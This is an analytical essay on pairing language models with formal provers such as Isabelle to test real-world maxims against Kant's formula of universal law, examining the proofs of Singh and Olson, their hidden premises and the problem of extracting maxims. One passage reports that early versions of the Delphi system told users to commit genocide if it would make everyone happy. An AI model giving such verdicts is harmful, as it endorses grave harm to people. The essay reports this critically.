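# Testing real-world maxims for universalizability with language models and formal provers

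## Kant's universal law test and the gap between formal versions and real situations

The formula of universal law is a test for the principles on which people act. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set it out in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as the first statement of his categorical imperative, a moral command that binds rational beings whatever they want. The formula tells an agent to act only on a principle that the agent can at the same time will as a universal law. It works more like a procedure than a list of right and wrong acts, since it takes a principle and returns a verdict. This has made it attractive to people who want machines to reason about ethics. Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization in 1976, and a version now runs in a prover, a program that uses fixed rules to derive conclusions from formally stated premises and can show each derivation. But a person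 still has to write the principle in logic first. Language models can read an ordinary account of what someone means to do, so they seem an obvious way to translate such accounts into logic.

### Maxims and the universalized world

*Maxim* is Kant's word for the principle an agent acts on, stated as an act done for a purpose. Many versions add the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the general form as doing A in circumstances C in order to bring about E.

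The same entry breaks the test into four steps, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls. First, the agent states the maxim. Second, the agent recasts it as a law of nature that everyone necessarily obeys, which gives the universalized world, an imagined world where everyone with the same purpose acts on the maxim. Third, the agent asks whether the maxim is conceivable in that world. Fourth, if it is, the agent asks whether a rational person could will to act on it there. If the maxim is inconceivable, the agent has a duty without exceptions, such as the duty not to make lying promises. If it is conceivable but nobody could rationally will it, the agent has a looser duty, such as helping others sometimes and to some extent.

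A man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan that he knows he can never repay. In the universalized world, everyone who needs money makes such promises, and so, in Kant's words, "no one would believe what was promised to him". The man's plan depends on lenders who trust promises, but the law he would have to will leaves no such lenders, so he may not act on the maxim.

The maxim alone contains no contradiction, since people can and do make lying promises when it benefits them. The contradiction appears only when the maxim is combined with the universal law and some facts about lending, namely that people notice how others behave and do not lend on promises they disbelieve. A prover needs such non-moral premises about people, causes and institutions before it can find any contradiction. The test does not depend on whether the man would *like* the universalized world. Korsgaard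 (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points out that what a person can will is not a matter of taste here, because on Kant's view everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty.

### What counts as a contradiction

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction the test should look for, and the choice changes the verdicts. On the logical contradiction reading, a maxim fails if the act becomes inconceivable once everyone performs it. This reading handles false promising well. Promising is a convention, and a convention stops existing when everyone breaks its rules, so a world where everyone made false promises would have to both contain such promises and lack them.

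The first step of Kant's test, which asks whether a world where everyone acts on a maxim is conceivable, handles violence badly. The philosopher Paul Dietrichson imagined a woman who resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not yet a proper maxim, since it gives no reason for the killing, and substitutes a mother who kills children that cry more than average at night so that she can get enough sleep. A world in which all mothers do this is horrible but conceivable. Killing depends on the laws of nature rather than on a convention, so it remains possible however common it becomes. Dietrichson wanted to rule out the case at the later step, as a maxim that one can conceive but not will. Korsgaard answers that this yields the wrong kind of duty, because the law may enforce the duty not to murder a child but cannot enforce the duties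 produced at that step.

Korsgaard's own proposal is the practical contradiction reading, under which a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its purpose in the universalized world. The lying promise fails because it would bring in no money. The argument for the mother is less direct. In the version Singh (2022) gives in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, a woman who wills to sleep also wills to be alive, and in a world where mothers kill noisy children, her own mother might have killed her in infancy. Korsgaard also discusses a teleological reading, under which a maxim must fit a nature where instincts and types of action have purposes of their own, but the recent formal versions of the test use the practical contradiction reading instead.

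Harm-based universalization, a test used in moral psychology, asks whether things would go badly if everyone felt free to act a certain way. It differs from Kant's test despite the similar name, and is close to how John Stuart Mill read Kant. Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction in immoral rules and shows only that their universal adoption would have consequences nobody would choose. Korsgaard rejects this as an account of Kant. She says that defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences could rescue the word "contradiction", but would assume the link between reason and morality that Kant set out to prove. Mill's version is still clear enough as a test in its own right.

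The practical contradiction test and the harm-based universalization test give opposite results in some ordinary cases. If everyone shopped at seven in the morning to avoid the crowd, the crowd would be there at seven, so this maxim fails the practical contradiction test. It passes the harm-based test because hardly any harm would follow. A boat owner who dumps rubbish at sea to save a trip to the tip would still save the trip if everyone did the same, so this maxim appears to pass the practical contradiction test. It fails the harm-based test because the sea would be ruined.

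Work on AI uses Kant's terms even more loosely. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposes an "AI Categorical Imperative" under which an AI acts only on maxims that the majority of humans require to become universal for AI. It describes checking candidate principles against this rule as universalizing a maxim. The check measures what most people demand and doesn't look for a contradiction or predict harm, so passing it would not show that a system can apply Kant's formula.

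### Machines that need their maxims ready-made

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006, reprinted 2011), Thomas Powers asks what a Kantian machine would have to compute and considers three views of how the categorical imperative works. On the first, mere consistency, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. The second, commonsense practical reasoning, would need a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The third, coherency, likens moral deliberation to belief revision, in which a whole body of beliefs is adjusted to fit something new. Powers had raised the main worry about mere consistency in an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, where he argued that the test may be vacuous because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. The lying promise is not obviously contradictory, so a machine that checked maxims for consistency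 and had no facts about trust would allow it.

Singh implemented the formula of universal law, on the practical contradiction reading, by adding it to a logic of obligation inside the prover Isabelle. Isabelle can then prove that lying is wrong and joking is not. The program can judge actions only after a person has represented them in its logic, and Singh says it is not ready for deployment. Using it on real decisions would require what Singh calls an "ethics engine", in which an input parser translates a moral dilemma into the logic, the universal law test produces a verdict, and an output parser turns the verdict into a prescription for action. Singh built the test and left the translation of real situations into maxims as an open problem.

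Singh's own example shows how much the input parser would have to do. An AI-operated drone must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory when shrapnel could well harm civilians in the hospital next door. Singh writes the maxim as bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, in order to end the war soon. A person or program must decide to include the hospital in that maxim and leave out the weather and the make of the drone. Singh considers choosing the morally relevant circumstances a central challenge of Kantian ethics itself, and holds that social context has to inform the choice. Singh suggests that future work might use rules of thumb for "moral closeness", or machine learning, to produce maxims.

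Four years later Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, makes the same assumption. Olson's logic expresses causes and purposes more fully than Singh's, and the paper works through proofs about false promising, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone. Because the logic includes purpose, it can condemn a killer's maxim without condemning a surgeon's, even though both may cut someone with a knife. But each proof begins from a maxim that Olson has written, which Olson calls "a sincere limitation". If the murder is described as destroying a collection of cells, which is accurate but incomplete, the maxim may come out as permissible. Olson's logic also leaves circumstances out of the maxim to guard against tailoring, which means describing a maxim so narrowly or so favourably that it passes. The paper concedes, citing Barbara Herman and O'Neill, that finding the proper description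 probably still takes moral judgment.

The toy-maxim limitation is that formal versions of Kant's test work on only a handful of maxims. Most come from the standard literature, where philosophers spent decades settling what the agent is doing, for what purpose, and which facts matter. An ordinary description leaves these questions open. For example, an employee's message about whether to tell a client that a delivery will be late may include twenty details but no purpose. A proof that the lying promise is wrong is evidence that the formalization matches Kant on a case where the answer was already known, but it is very little evidence about the employee's case.

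### Dividing the work between a language model and a prover

A prover works well where the rules are fixed, because it checks each step of a derivation. Isabelle can also list the facts a proof used, so a critic can see which premises to challenge. But a prover cannot interpret the employee's message or determine whether a premise is true. For example, one premise in Singh's proof about lying is that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle can establish what follows from this premise, and could do so just as strictly for the opposite premise, but it cannot establish whether people really behave that way.

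Language models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can take in an untidy description, propose what the person is trying to do, and supply everyday facts about lenders, clients and late deliveries that nobody has written in logic, but they also make things up. *IsabeLLM* (2026), an interface between a language model and Isabelle, sorts the errors that appear when Isabelle processes the model's proofs, including nonexistent facts and proof methods and broken syntax. These errors are harmless because they stop the build, and the software can then remove them or send the proof back to the model. A background fact that is false but well formed can pass through the build undetected.

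Another weakness of a model that gives moral verdicts by itself is that nobody can determine where its answers come from. Singh makes this complaint about Delphi, a 2021 system that learned from a dataset of human moral judgments and had no explicit ethical theory behind its own. Early versions told users to commit genocide if it would make everyone happy. That is weak evidence about the answers of models in 2026, but better answers do not by themselves show where they came from. A current model will readily write out reasons for its verdict, but those reasons are more text from the same model, and no fixed rules have checked that the verdict follows from them.

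This is why there is interest in hybrid systems, in which a language model supplies the inputs and a symbolic or mathematical component computes the verdict. The language model first produces an explicit maxim from an ordinary-language description, a step called maxim extraction. If a prover computes the verdict, the language model must also translate ordinary language into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. If a numerical model computes it, a person instead writes equations for what happens as more and more people act on the maxim, and the language model fills in the quantities. The table compares these designs with the existing prover and with a language model working alone.

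| Design | Who states the maxim | Who supplies background facts | Who makes them formal | What reaches the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover without a language model (Singh) | A person | A person | A person | Prover |
| Model extracts, prover decides | Language model | Language model or a person | Language model | Prover |
| Model extracts, numerical model decides | Language model | Language model, as estimated quantities | A person, who writes the equations | Calculation |
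| Model decides alone | Language model | Language model, often without stating them | Nobody | Language model |

When a language model extracts the maxim and the facts and a prover decides the verdict, the prover guarantees only that the verdict follows from what it was given. The accuracy of the maxim and the facts depends on the language model, unless a person or another check corrects them.

A search in October 2026 found no published system that starts from a natural description of a maxim, tests the maxim with a mechanized universal-law prover, and reports measured results. The search consisted of three queries to the preprint server arXiv and could easily have missed a system that appeared elsewhere or under another name. It did find plenty of work that applies the same methods to other problems. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, describes a two-stage pipeline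 as common practice. A model translates ordinary language into a symbolic program, and an external solver executes it. Researchers have used this pipeline for arithmetic and for reading statutes. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) studies a game in which players describe words and then vote. A language model writes rules about each player from that player's past statements, autoformalization translates the rules into Isabelle's language, and Isabelle checks whether a theorem about the word on the player's own card follows.

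The closest work seems to be *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which covers verifiable language-model reasoning under a choice of logics. It cites a collection of stories about norms and actions, as well as LogiKEy, the framework for ethical reasoning in Isabelle that Singh built on. So the components exist, but the search found no work that combines them to apply Kant's test and measures how often the result is right.

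## What a formal prover computes and which facts it must be given

The premises that people wrote for the existing proofs show what a language model would have to supply. Isabelle has checked every step of Singh's proofs. The newer logic, which Olson calls the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), consists of a set of rules and three written proofs. Olson's paper, a preprint posted in April 2026 without peer review, describes no program that runs them.

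### The input to Singh's prover

Singh represents a maxim as three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. The logic evaluates these parts in possible worlds, meaning complete alternative ways that things could be. C and G are sentences that are true or false in a world. The act is a sentence with a gap for a person, such as "... falsely promises to repay a loan", and it becomes true or false once a name fills the gap. Singh then defines three terms:

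- A person *wills* the maxim if that person does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* for a person if G comes about whenever the person wills the maxim, and never otherwise.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* if it is not effective when everybody wills it.

The "never otherwise" in the definition of effectiveness is strict. Eating an apple to end hunger isn't effective in this sense, because bread also ends hunger.

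Singh adds the formula of universal law to the logic as an axiom that a maxim is prohibited if it is well formed and not universalizable. The axiom doesn't imply that a universalizable maxim is permissible, so a proof of permissibility must rely on the underlying logic of obligation or on the premises.

Singh added the phrase "well formed" after finding, while building the system, that the axiom makes the logic inconsistent if it also applies to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". This condition excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh considers this a small philosophical discovery, because the literature had not discussed such maxims and they could not guide anyone's action.

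To judge lies and jokes, the prover also needs definitions of them. Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires that someone believe it. A joke has the same kind of act, but its goal does not require belief. The proofs about both include the premise that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters, which Singh calls the convention of trust. This premise is meant to show that universal lying defeats the liar's goal, so that the maxim is not effective. A joke told for amusement can still amuse people who don't believe it. These definitions are thin, as Singh acknowledges, since they leave out the liar's intent and humour. A practical joke that works only while its victim believes it would count as a lie.

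### The premises that Singh's proofs use

The proof that lying is prohibited starts from five premises, but its printed steps cite only three: the maxim has a circumstance, an act and a goal; it is well formed; and the circumstances hold in every world. The steps omit the definition of lying and the convention of trust, even though the argument needs the convention of trust to show that universal lying defeats the liar's goal.

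The explanation seems to be the well-formedness condition. In English, Singh asks only that the circumstances not contain the act and the goal. The printed formula is much stronger because it requires "if C then G" and "if C then A" to both be false in every world. In classical logic, an "if ... then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. The formula therefore requires that in every world the circumstances hold, the person does not do the act, and the goal is not achieved.

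Nobody ever acts on a maxim like that, so there is no world in which everybody wills it. In classical logic, a conditional is true when its "if" part is never true, and the definition of "not universalizable" is such a conditional. Read literally, the definitions therefore make every well-formed maxim not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it, whether it concerns lying or watering the plants.

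This reading also undermines the result about joking. The proof assumes that the joking maxim is well formed, so the axiom should prohibit it, but Isabelle proves it permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", Isabelle can reach both verdicts only from contradictory premises, and anything follows from those. Running Singh's code without the definition of lying and the convention of trust would show whether the lying proof needs them. A weaker condition would fit the English better. It would require at least one world where the circumstances hold without the act or the goal. The lying proof would then need another reason for the goal to fail, and the convention of trust is the obvious candidate.

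A third proof has a similar gap, which Singh points out. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Critics of Kant say that the formula of universal law forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the lies. Korsgaard replies that the murderer hides his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. Singh writes her assumptions into the logic:

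- If the murderer believes that the victim is out, the victim is safe.
- People disbelieve a statement when they think the speaker is lying.
- When everyone acts on a maxim, people notice.

Isabelle then proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and so go unused. The printed step cites only that the murderer's maxim is well formed and that the murderer is at the door. The proof therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without using her argument, and it would still hold if her assumptions about belief were false.

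Singh also ran eight tests of how well the system matches Kantian ethics in general. They include whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing. Singh's version passes all eight, Kroy's 1976 formalization passes two, and the base logic passes none. These are good tests of the axiom, but a system can pass them even if a particular proof does not use the facts meant to support it. The abstract of Singh's thesis on the same system claims that it can judge actions "given minimal factual background", but the printed proofs seem to use even less background than that.

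### How FULL turns a maxim into a universal law

Olson writes a maxim as For(act, purpose), with no place for circumstances. In the main example, Karli wants to travel but lacks the money, and considers promising to repay her friend Jan with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is For(Karli makes a false promise to Jan, Karli has travel money). Four of FULL's rules matter most for what follows:

- **R2:** Nobody wills something and also wills its opposite.
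- **R3:** Whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- **R5:** Someone who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose.
- **R6:** If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

Olson defends R6 by arguing that a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause of the purpose, but the rule's conclusion is that the act *is* a cause.

To universalize a maxim, FULL replaces the names in it with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", and anyone named only in the act becomes "someone". Karli's maxim becomes the law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. FULL leaves descriptions unchanged, so the law still concerns travel money. If Karli's purpose were to have money for a trip to Lisbon in May, the law would cover far fewer people.

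FULL then takes a list of background facts and adds the assumptions that Karli wills the universal law and that she wills to act on her own maxim. The maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows and permissible otherwise. An act is obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

### The false-promise proof, line by line

Olson gives FULL three facts for this case:

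- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay causes the promiser to have travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law, under which everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise. By B1 there is such a person, so by R3 Karli wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
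2. By B3, she also wills that nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills that promising to repay never causes anyone to have travel money.
4. A false promise is a kind of promise. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have the money.
5. By R2, it follows that she does *not* will that her false promise causes her to have the money.
6. But Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R6 and R3, she *does* will that her false promise causes her to have the money.
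7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The proof never uses a premise that false promising is wrong, which supports Olson's claim that FULL needs no built-in moral intuition about particular acts. But it does use many other inputs, and a person wrote all of them. The table lists them alongside the inputs to the lying proof.

| Input | Lying proof (Singh) | False-promise proof (Olson) |
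|---|---|---|
| The maxim | Circumstances, act and goal | Act and purpose |
| What the act is | A lie is a known falsehood told for a goal that requires belief | A false promise is a kind of promise |
| When people believe others | If everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it | People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3) |
| What causes what | Nothing beyond the definition of the goal | A promise brings in money only if the recipient believes it (B2) |
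| What other people want | Nothing, since the test assumes that everyone wills the maxim | Somebody else wants travel money (B1) |
| Technical conditions | The maxim is well formed and its circumstances hold in every world | The facts do not contradict each other |

In a hybrid where a prover decides, a language model would have to produce everything in the right-hand columns, in a form the prover accepts. This takes judgment even for an ordinary-looking fact like B1. Olson calls B1 a strong assumption and defends it on the grounds that Karli can never be certain that nobody else shares her aim. This supports the claim that somebody *might* want travel money, but B1 is the claim that somebody does.

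### One false promise destroys all belief

B3 looks like common sense, but it is far too strong. Under B3, if one person anywhere makes a false promise to repay, nobody believes any promise to repay. Karli's maxim already includes one false promise, which is her own. The contradiction therefore appears without the universal law:

1. Karli wills to act on her maxim. By R5 and R3, she wills that she makes a false promise.
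2. By B3, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills that her promise does not cause her to have the money.
4. By R6, she wills that it does.

R2 rules out willing both. This derivation uses neither B1 nor the assumption that Karli wills the universal law. FULL therefore reaches the verdict most people expect, but that verdict does not depend on the question "what if everyone did that?"

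With the same facts, FULL would also find honest promises to repay impermissible. Suppose someone adds the true statement that a person once made a false promise to repay. Then nobody believes such promises (B3), and they never bring in money (B2). If Karli sincerely promises to repay Jan, R6 still requires her to will that her promise will bring in the money, which contradicts the facts.

Olson's other two proofs do not have this problem. In the murder case, Karli wants to kill a rival candidate, Jan, to get a job and keep it securely. The facts are that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody wants to be hired over Karli. Karli's own crime does not put her in danger, so the contradiction appears only when her rivals kill too under a universal law. In the third case, Karli refuses ever to help anyone because she wants more leisure. The facts are that everyone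 wants leisure and that nobody can live without help from someone else. Other people can still help Karli if only she refuses, so the contradiction again appears only when everyone refuses.

Olson concedes part of the problem. Citing Powers, Olson notes that practices such as promising survive occasional breaches and that the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" in future work.

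This change would make B3 more plausible, but the rest of the proof would have to change too. If people believe promises as long as most are honest, one extra false promise would no longer destroy belief, and B1 supplies only one other person who wants travel money. The proof would need premises stating how many borrowers share Karli's purpose, what share of all promises would then be false, and how many broken promises lenders tolerate. Singh's convention of trust has the opposite fault. It has consequences only when everyone utters the falsehood, so if a single person refrains, it implies nothing about whether anyone believes the falsehood. Real lenders are somewhere between these extremes.

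### Missing and contradictory facts

FULL permits a maxim when no contradiction follows, so it permits more maxims when it is given fewer background facts. If the murder proof omits the fact that somebody wants to be hired over Karli, the universal law gives nobody a reason to murder her, no contradiction follows, and FULL permits the murder. With no background facts at all, FULL would permit the false promise, the murder and the refusal to help.

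Olson also includes a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. This rule doesn't protect against missing facts. In FULL, the absence of a contradiction establishes permissibility, so the default rule applies only once a contradiction has been found. Olson explains that FULL permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient because surgery would still save lives if everyone acted this way, but FULL would give the same verdict if it had no facts about surgery.

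Adding facts can turn a permission into a prohibition but not the reverse. FULL uses ordinary deduction, so if a contradiction follows from a list of facts, it still follows when more facts are added. Suppose a language model supplies B3 and later adds that Jan is holding Karli's car as security for the loan. The new fact might matter a great deal to a human judge, but the prohibition in FULL remains until somebody weakens B3.

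True facts can also produce strange prohibitions. Suppose Karli buys a lottery ticket to get travel money, and the facts include that the ticket will not cause her to have the money. By R6, she wills that the ticket will cause her to have it, so a contradiction follows and FULL declares the purchase morally impermissible. But Karli's plan would fail even if nobody else adopted her maxim, which makes it foolish rather than wrong.

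Contradictory facts cause the most serious errors. Olson assumes that the facts are consistent but gives no method for checking this. An inconsistent list of facts implies a contradiction whatever the maxim, so FULL prohibits every act. FULL also classifies an act as obligatory when omitting it is impermissible, so every act becomes obligatory too.

An ordinary story could easily cause this. By R5, someone who acts on a maxim does the act, and by R6, the act causes the purpose. By R1, if an act occurs, whatever it causes also occurs. Together these rules imply that anyone who acts on a maxim achieves its purpose. Suppose the background facts include that Dan applied for a job to earn money but earned none because the employer turned him down. These facts contradict the rules even if they are true, so including them would lead FULL to prohibit all of Karli's maxims.

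### What a consistency checker can detect

Isabelle comes with Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples and can look for contradictory facts. Blanchette and Nipkow explain in *Nitpick* that it looks for a finite model, which is a small imaginary world where every formula on a list is true. Nitpick fixes the number of individuals of each type, translates the search into a problem about true and false values, and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds no model, Nitpick tries other numbers.

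*Picking Nits*, the Nitpick user's guide (Blanchette, 2025), explains how to test whether a set of axioms is consistent. The user asks Nitpick to refute the formula "False". "False" is false in every model, so any model of the axioms refutes it. If Nitpick finds a model, the axioms are consistent. If it finds none, they may be inconsistent, but the failed search does not prove it. By default Nitpick tries only up to ten individuals of a type, and some consistent axioms have only larger or infinite models.

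Singh first used Nitpick to find a counterexample to the formula of universal law in the base logic, with one person and one world, which shows that the formula does not already follow from that logic. Singh then added the formula as an axiom, and Nitpick found a model with two people and one world, which shows that the axiom is consistent with the rest of the logic. But this second search did not include the premises of the lying and joking proofs. Adding the joking premises would be a simple way to test the suspicion that they contradict the axiom, since Nitpick will find no model if they do.

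Nitpick can also hint at missing facts. Blanchette and Nipkow cite anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" people first give to an interactive prover don't hold, typically because of a typo or a missing assumption. Suppose somebody encoded FULL in Isabelle, removed B3 and asked whether a contradiction still follows. Nitpick might return a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises and lenders believe them anyway. This could show the user that the proof lacks a fact about trust, but only if the user, or a language model acting for the user, recognizes that lenders don't behave that way.

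FULL would need such a model finder for its permissions too. Showing that a maxim is permissible means showing that no contradiction can *ever* be derived, and no general procedure can do this in every case for a logic with quantifiers like FULL. Running a prover for an hour without finding a contradiction is not enough, but in many cases a finite model of the facts and the two added assumptions would be. So far Olson has given FULL only rules of derivation and has left an account of its models largely to future work.

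A consistency checker cannot detect a false fact that is consistent with the others. B1, B2 and B3 are all true in a world where nobody makes false promises and everyone believes promises, so they pass the check even though B3 is very wrong about real lenders. If we replace B3 with the claim that lenders believe promises no matter how many people break them, the list still passes, but FULL now permits Karli's false promise.

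Two other checks would have exposed the problem with B3. One is to rerun the derivation without the universal law. If the contradiction remains, universalization did not produce it. A program could do this for any maxim without being given any facts about lending. The other is to test whether FULL permits an honest promise under the same facts, although someone has to know beforehand that it should. A more careful premise could pass both checks and still be false. For example, it might state that lenders stop believing promises once one borrower in twenty defaults, when real lenders tolerate many more defaults than that. Only evidence about lenders would reveal the error.

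## Extracting a maxim from a description of a situation

Better facts about lenders would not help a prover that received the wrong maxim. Singh and Olson wrote their maxims by hand, but in a hybrid system a language model would have to write them from whatever a person types. It would have to identify who is acting, what they are doing, for what purpose and in what circumstances, and then choose how general the wording should be. Language models summarize well, but this task also takes some moral thought, because the model has to decide which details ought to affect the verdict and keep those in the maxim.

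### What the model has to decide

The agent is usually obvious, but in Singh's drone example, the agent that bombs the factory next to the hospital could be the drone, its operator or the army. The choice determines who "everyone" is in the universalized world.

Describing the act is harder, because every act has many true descriptions. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, retells an example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a village's water supply, poisoning the people who live there and killing a group of war criminals. These descriptions differ greatly in moral significance. Anscombe argued in 1958 that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". O'Neill answers that this difficulty, if it is one, affects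 nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian one Anscombe preferred. A hybrid therefore could not escape it by replacing Kant's test with another theory.

Olson's murder case shows how a bad description can block a proof. If "Karli murders Jan" becomes "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the background fact about when murder secures a job no longer applies, because no listed fact connects cells with murder. No contradiction follows, so FULL permits the act, even though the reasoning contains no mistake. Olson also mentions Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing that the man was his father, and so could not have given the description that mattered most.

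People often describe what they did without stating their purpose. Suppose someone writes, "I told my neighbour that her singing was lovely." If the purpose was to make her believe it, the maxim fails the practical contradiction test, because nobody would believe such compliments if everyone gave them to bad singers. If the purpose was to end the conversation politely, the compliment would still work even if nobody took it literally. The message fits both purposes, so the verdict depends on which one the model fills in.

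The circumstances included in a maxim are selected from an endless list. Singh's drone maxim includes the war and the hospital. Without the hospital, it becomes a maxim of bombing a factory to end a war, which leaves out the main reason for doubting that the act is right. Whoever writes the maxim must also choose how general to make it, since someone who lies to a statistics instructor is also lying to a teacher and to a person in authority.

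### One lie and four maxims

The following example is constructed. A student's childcare fell through, so she could not finish an essay on time. Her department gives extensions for illness but has no rule about childcare. She told her instructor that she had been ill, and the instructor gave her three more days. A language model could extract at least four maxims from this account:

- **The general lie:** When I need more time for coursework, I will falsely say that I was ill, in order to get an extension.
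- **The carer's lie:** When caring for a child leaves me short of time and the rules make no allowance for it, I will falsely say that I was ill, in order to get an extension.
- **The one-essay lie:** When I need more time for the essay due on 14 October in my medieval history seminar, I will falsely say that I was ill, in order to get an extension.
- **The plain request:** When I need more time for coursework, I will ask for it, in order to get an extension.

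The general lie probably fails. Suppose 20 of an instructor's 200 students fall ill during the term and another 80 run short of time for other reasons. If all 80 claim to be ill, only 20 of the 100 claims are true. Instructors in the universalized world know about this practice, so they would stop giving extensions on a student's word alone, and the lie would no longer work.

Whether the carer's maxim passes depends only on how many students share her circumstances. If 4 of the 80 are carers, the instructor receives 24 claims, of which 20 are true. An instructor might well go on trusting students at that rate, in which case the lie still works and the maxim passes. An evening course for working parents could have 40 such carers, and then two claims in three would be false and the maxim would probably fail. The unfairness of the rules doesn't affect either result, though a reader may think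 it excuses the student. A maxim of lying for extensions only when one shares a birthday with the instructor would also pass, because so few students would meet the condition.

The one-essay lie passes even more easily. If only one of the seminar's six students needs more time, the universal law adds no lies to those people already tell. The universalized world is then the same as the actual one, so the test finds no contradiction. The lie could still fail if three classmates also needed more time, because four sudden illnesses in a class of six would make most instructors suspicious.

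The plain request also passes. If everyone who needed more time asked for it, instructors would receive more requests and might refuse some, but asking would not destroy anyone's trust. The description is true, since the student did ask for more time, but it leaves out the false statement that got her the extension.

A prover given suitable facts could reject the general lie but not the other three, without making an error in any derivation.

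### Tailoring and honest correction

The one-essay lie is a clear case of tailoring. Singh gives a shorter one: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." This maxim passes the test, although it should fail. One could reply that a person's name is not morally relevant, but Singh points out that this reply requires a definition of moral relevance, which the system doesn't have.

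An extractor that always chose the more general maxim would avoid this problem but create another. Singh discusses a maxim that begins "When I am a man" and has the agent marry another man in order to share his life. Critics of Kant worry that it fails, because if all men married men, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often answer that the maxim is badly worded. The right version begins "When I love a man", and everyone could act on that. Finding this version takes a piece of social knowledge, namely that people generally marry for love and not solely because of their partner's gender. (The critics' version does not clearly fail the practical contradiction test anyway, since two men could still spend their lives together in a world without children.)

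Adding John Doe's name and replacing "I am a man" with "I love a man" both change the circumstances, and both are supposed to turn a failing maxim into a passing one. But love explains why the man marries, whereas John Doe would tell the same lie under any other name. This suggests asking of each circumstance whether the person would still have acted this way without it.

The question rules out the one-essay lie, since the student would presumably have lied about an essay for another seminar too. It doesn't settle whether her maxim is the general lie or the carer's lie, because we can't tell from her account whether she would also have lied after oversleeping. It also doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict. If she really would lie only when childcare fell through, the carer's lie is her sincere maxim, and it still passes merely because few students are in her position.

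### Herman and O'Neill on relevant descriptions

Barbara Herman proposed an answer to the problem of relevant descriptions in 1985 and developed it in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). Herman accepts that Kant's test cannot guide people unless they already have some understanding of what they are doing. She thinks this understanding comes from "rules of moral salience", which direct attention to the features of a situation that raise a moral question. People typically learn these rules as children growing up in a society. The rules can indicate that an action needs a justification, but in Herman's words they "do not themselves generate duties".

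A student who had absorbed such rules would notice that she was deceiving someone. She could not then honestly offer the plain request as her maxim, because it leaves out the deception, which is what needs justifying.

O'Neill doubts that the rules can stay in this modest role. She thinks Herman is torn between treating them as preparation for Kant's test and treating them as an independent basis for moral judgment, which would greatly reduce the test's role. The same doubt applies to a hybrid of a language model and a prover. If the model must recognize that deception needs a justification before it can write an acceptable maxim, it has made a good part of the moral judgment before the prover starts.

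O'Neill's own answer relies on the agent's intentions. Her book on Kant, *Acting on Principle*, first published in 1975, devotes one chapter to the problem of relevant act descriptions and the next to a solution that begins from maxims, ends and intentions. In the introduction to the second edition, she describes principles as guiding action by shaping it rather than by setting it in motion. In a passage from her 1985 essay "Consistency in Action", reproduced in *Reading Onora O'Neill*, she says that Kant's test applies to the underlying intention, the one that guides and controls a person's more specific intentions.

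The underlying intention gives an extractor something definite to look for. The student may have intended to write before noon, mention a fever and sound apologetic, but all of these served a plan to get more time by deceiving her instructor. The plain request cannot be the underlying intention, because it does not explain why she invented a fever. The date of the essay explains nothing either. The general lie and the carer's lie both remain possible, and choosing between them would require more facts about the student.

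Herman's and O'Neill's accounts set different standards for a good extraction. For O'Neill, an extracted maxim is a claim about a person's intention, and it can be false. Herman's rules pick out the features of a situation that deserve attention, which the person may overlook. A model could report someone's intention accurately and still omit the most important feature of the case because the person never noticed it. A rigid format would not prevent this. O'Neill now says she would not take "quite so austere and formal" an approach to the structure of maxims as she did in 1975, although she still sees its advantages.

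### Sanwoolu's case for transformers

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) makes the most direct argument that language models can extract a maxim from a description of a situation. It starts from an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Kant's formula can test a maxim once it is written, but Dancy says it provides no way to decide which of these facts the maxim should include.

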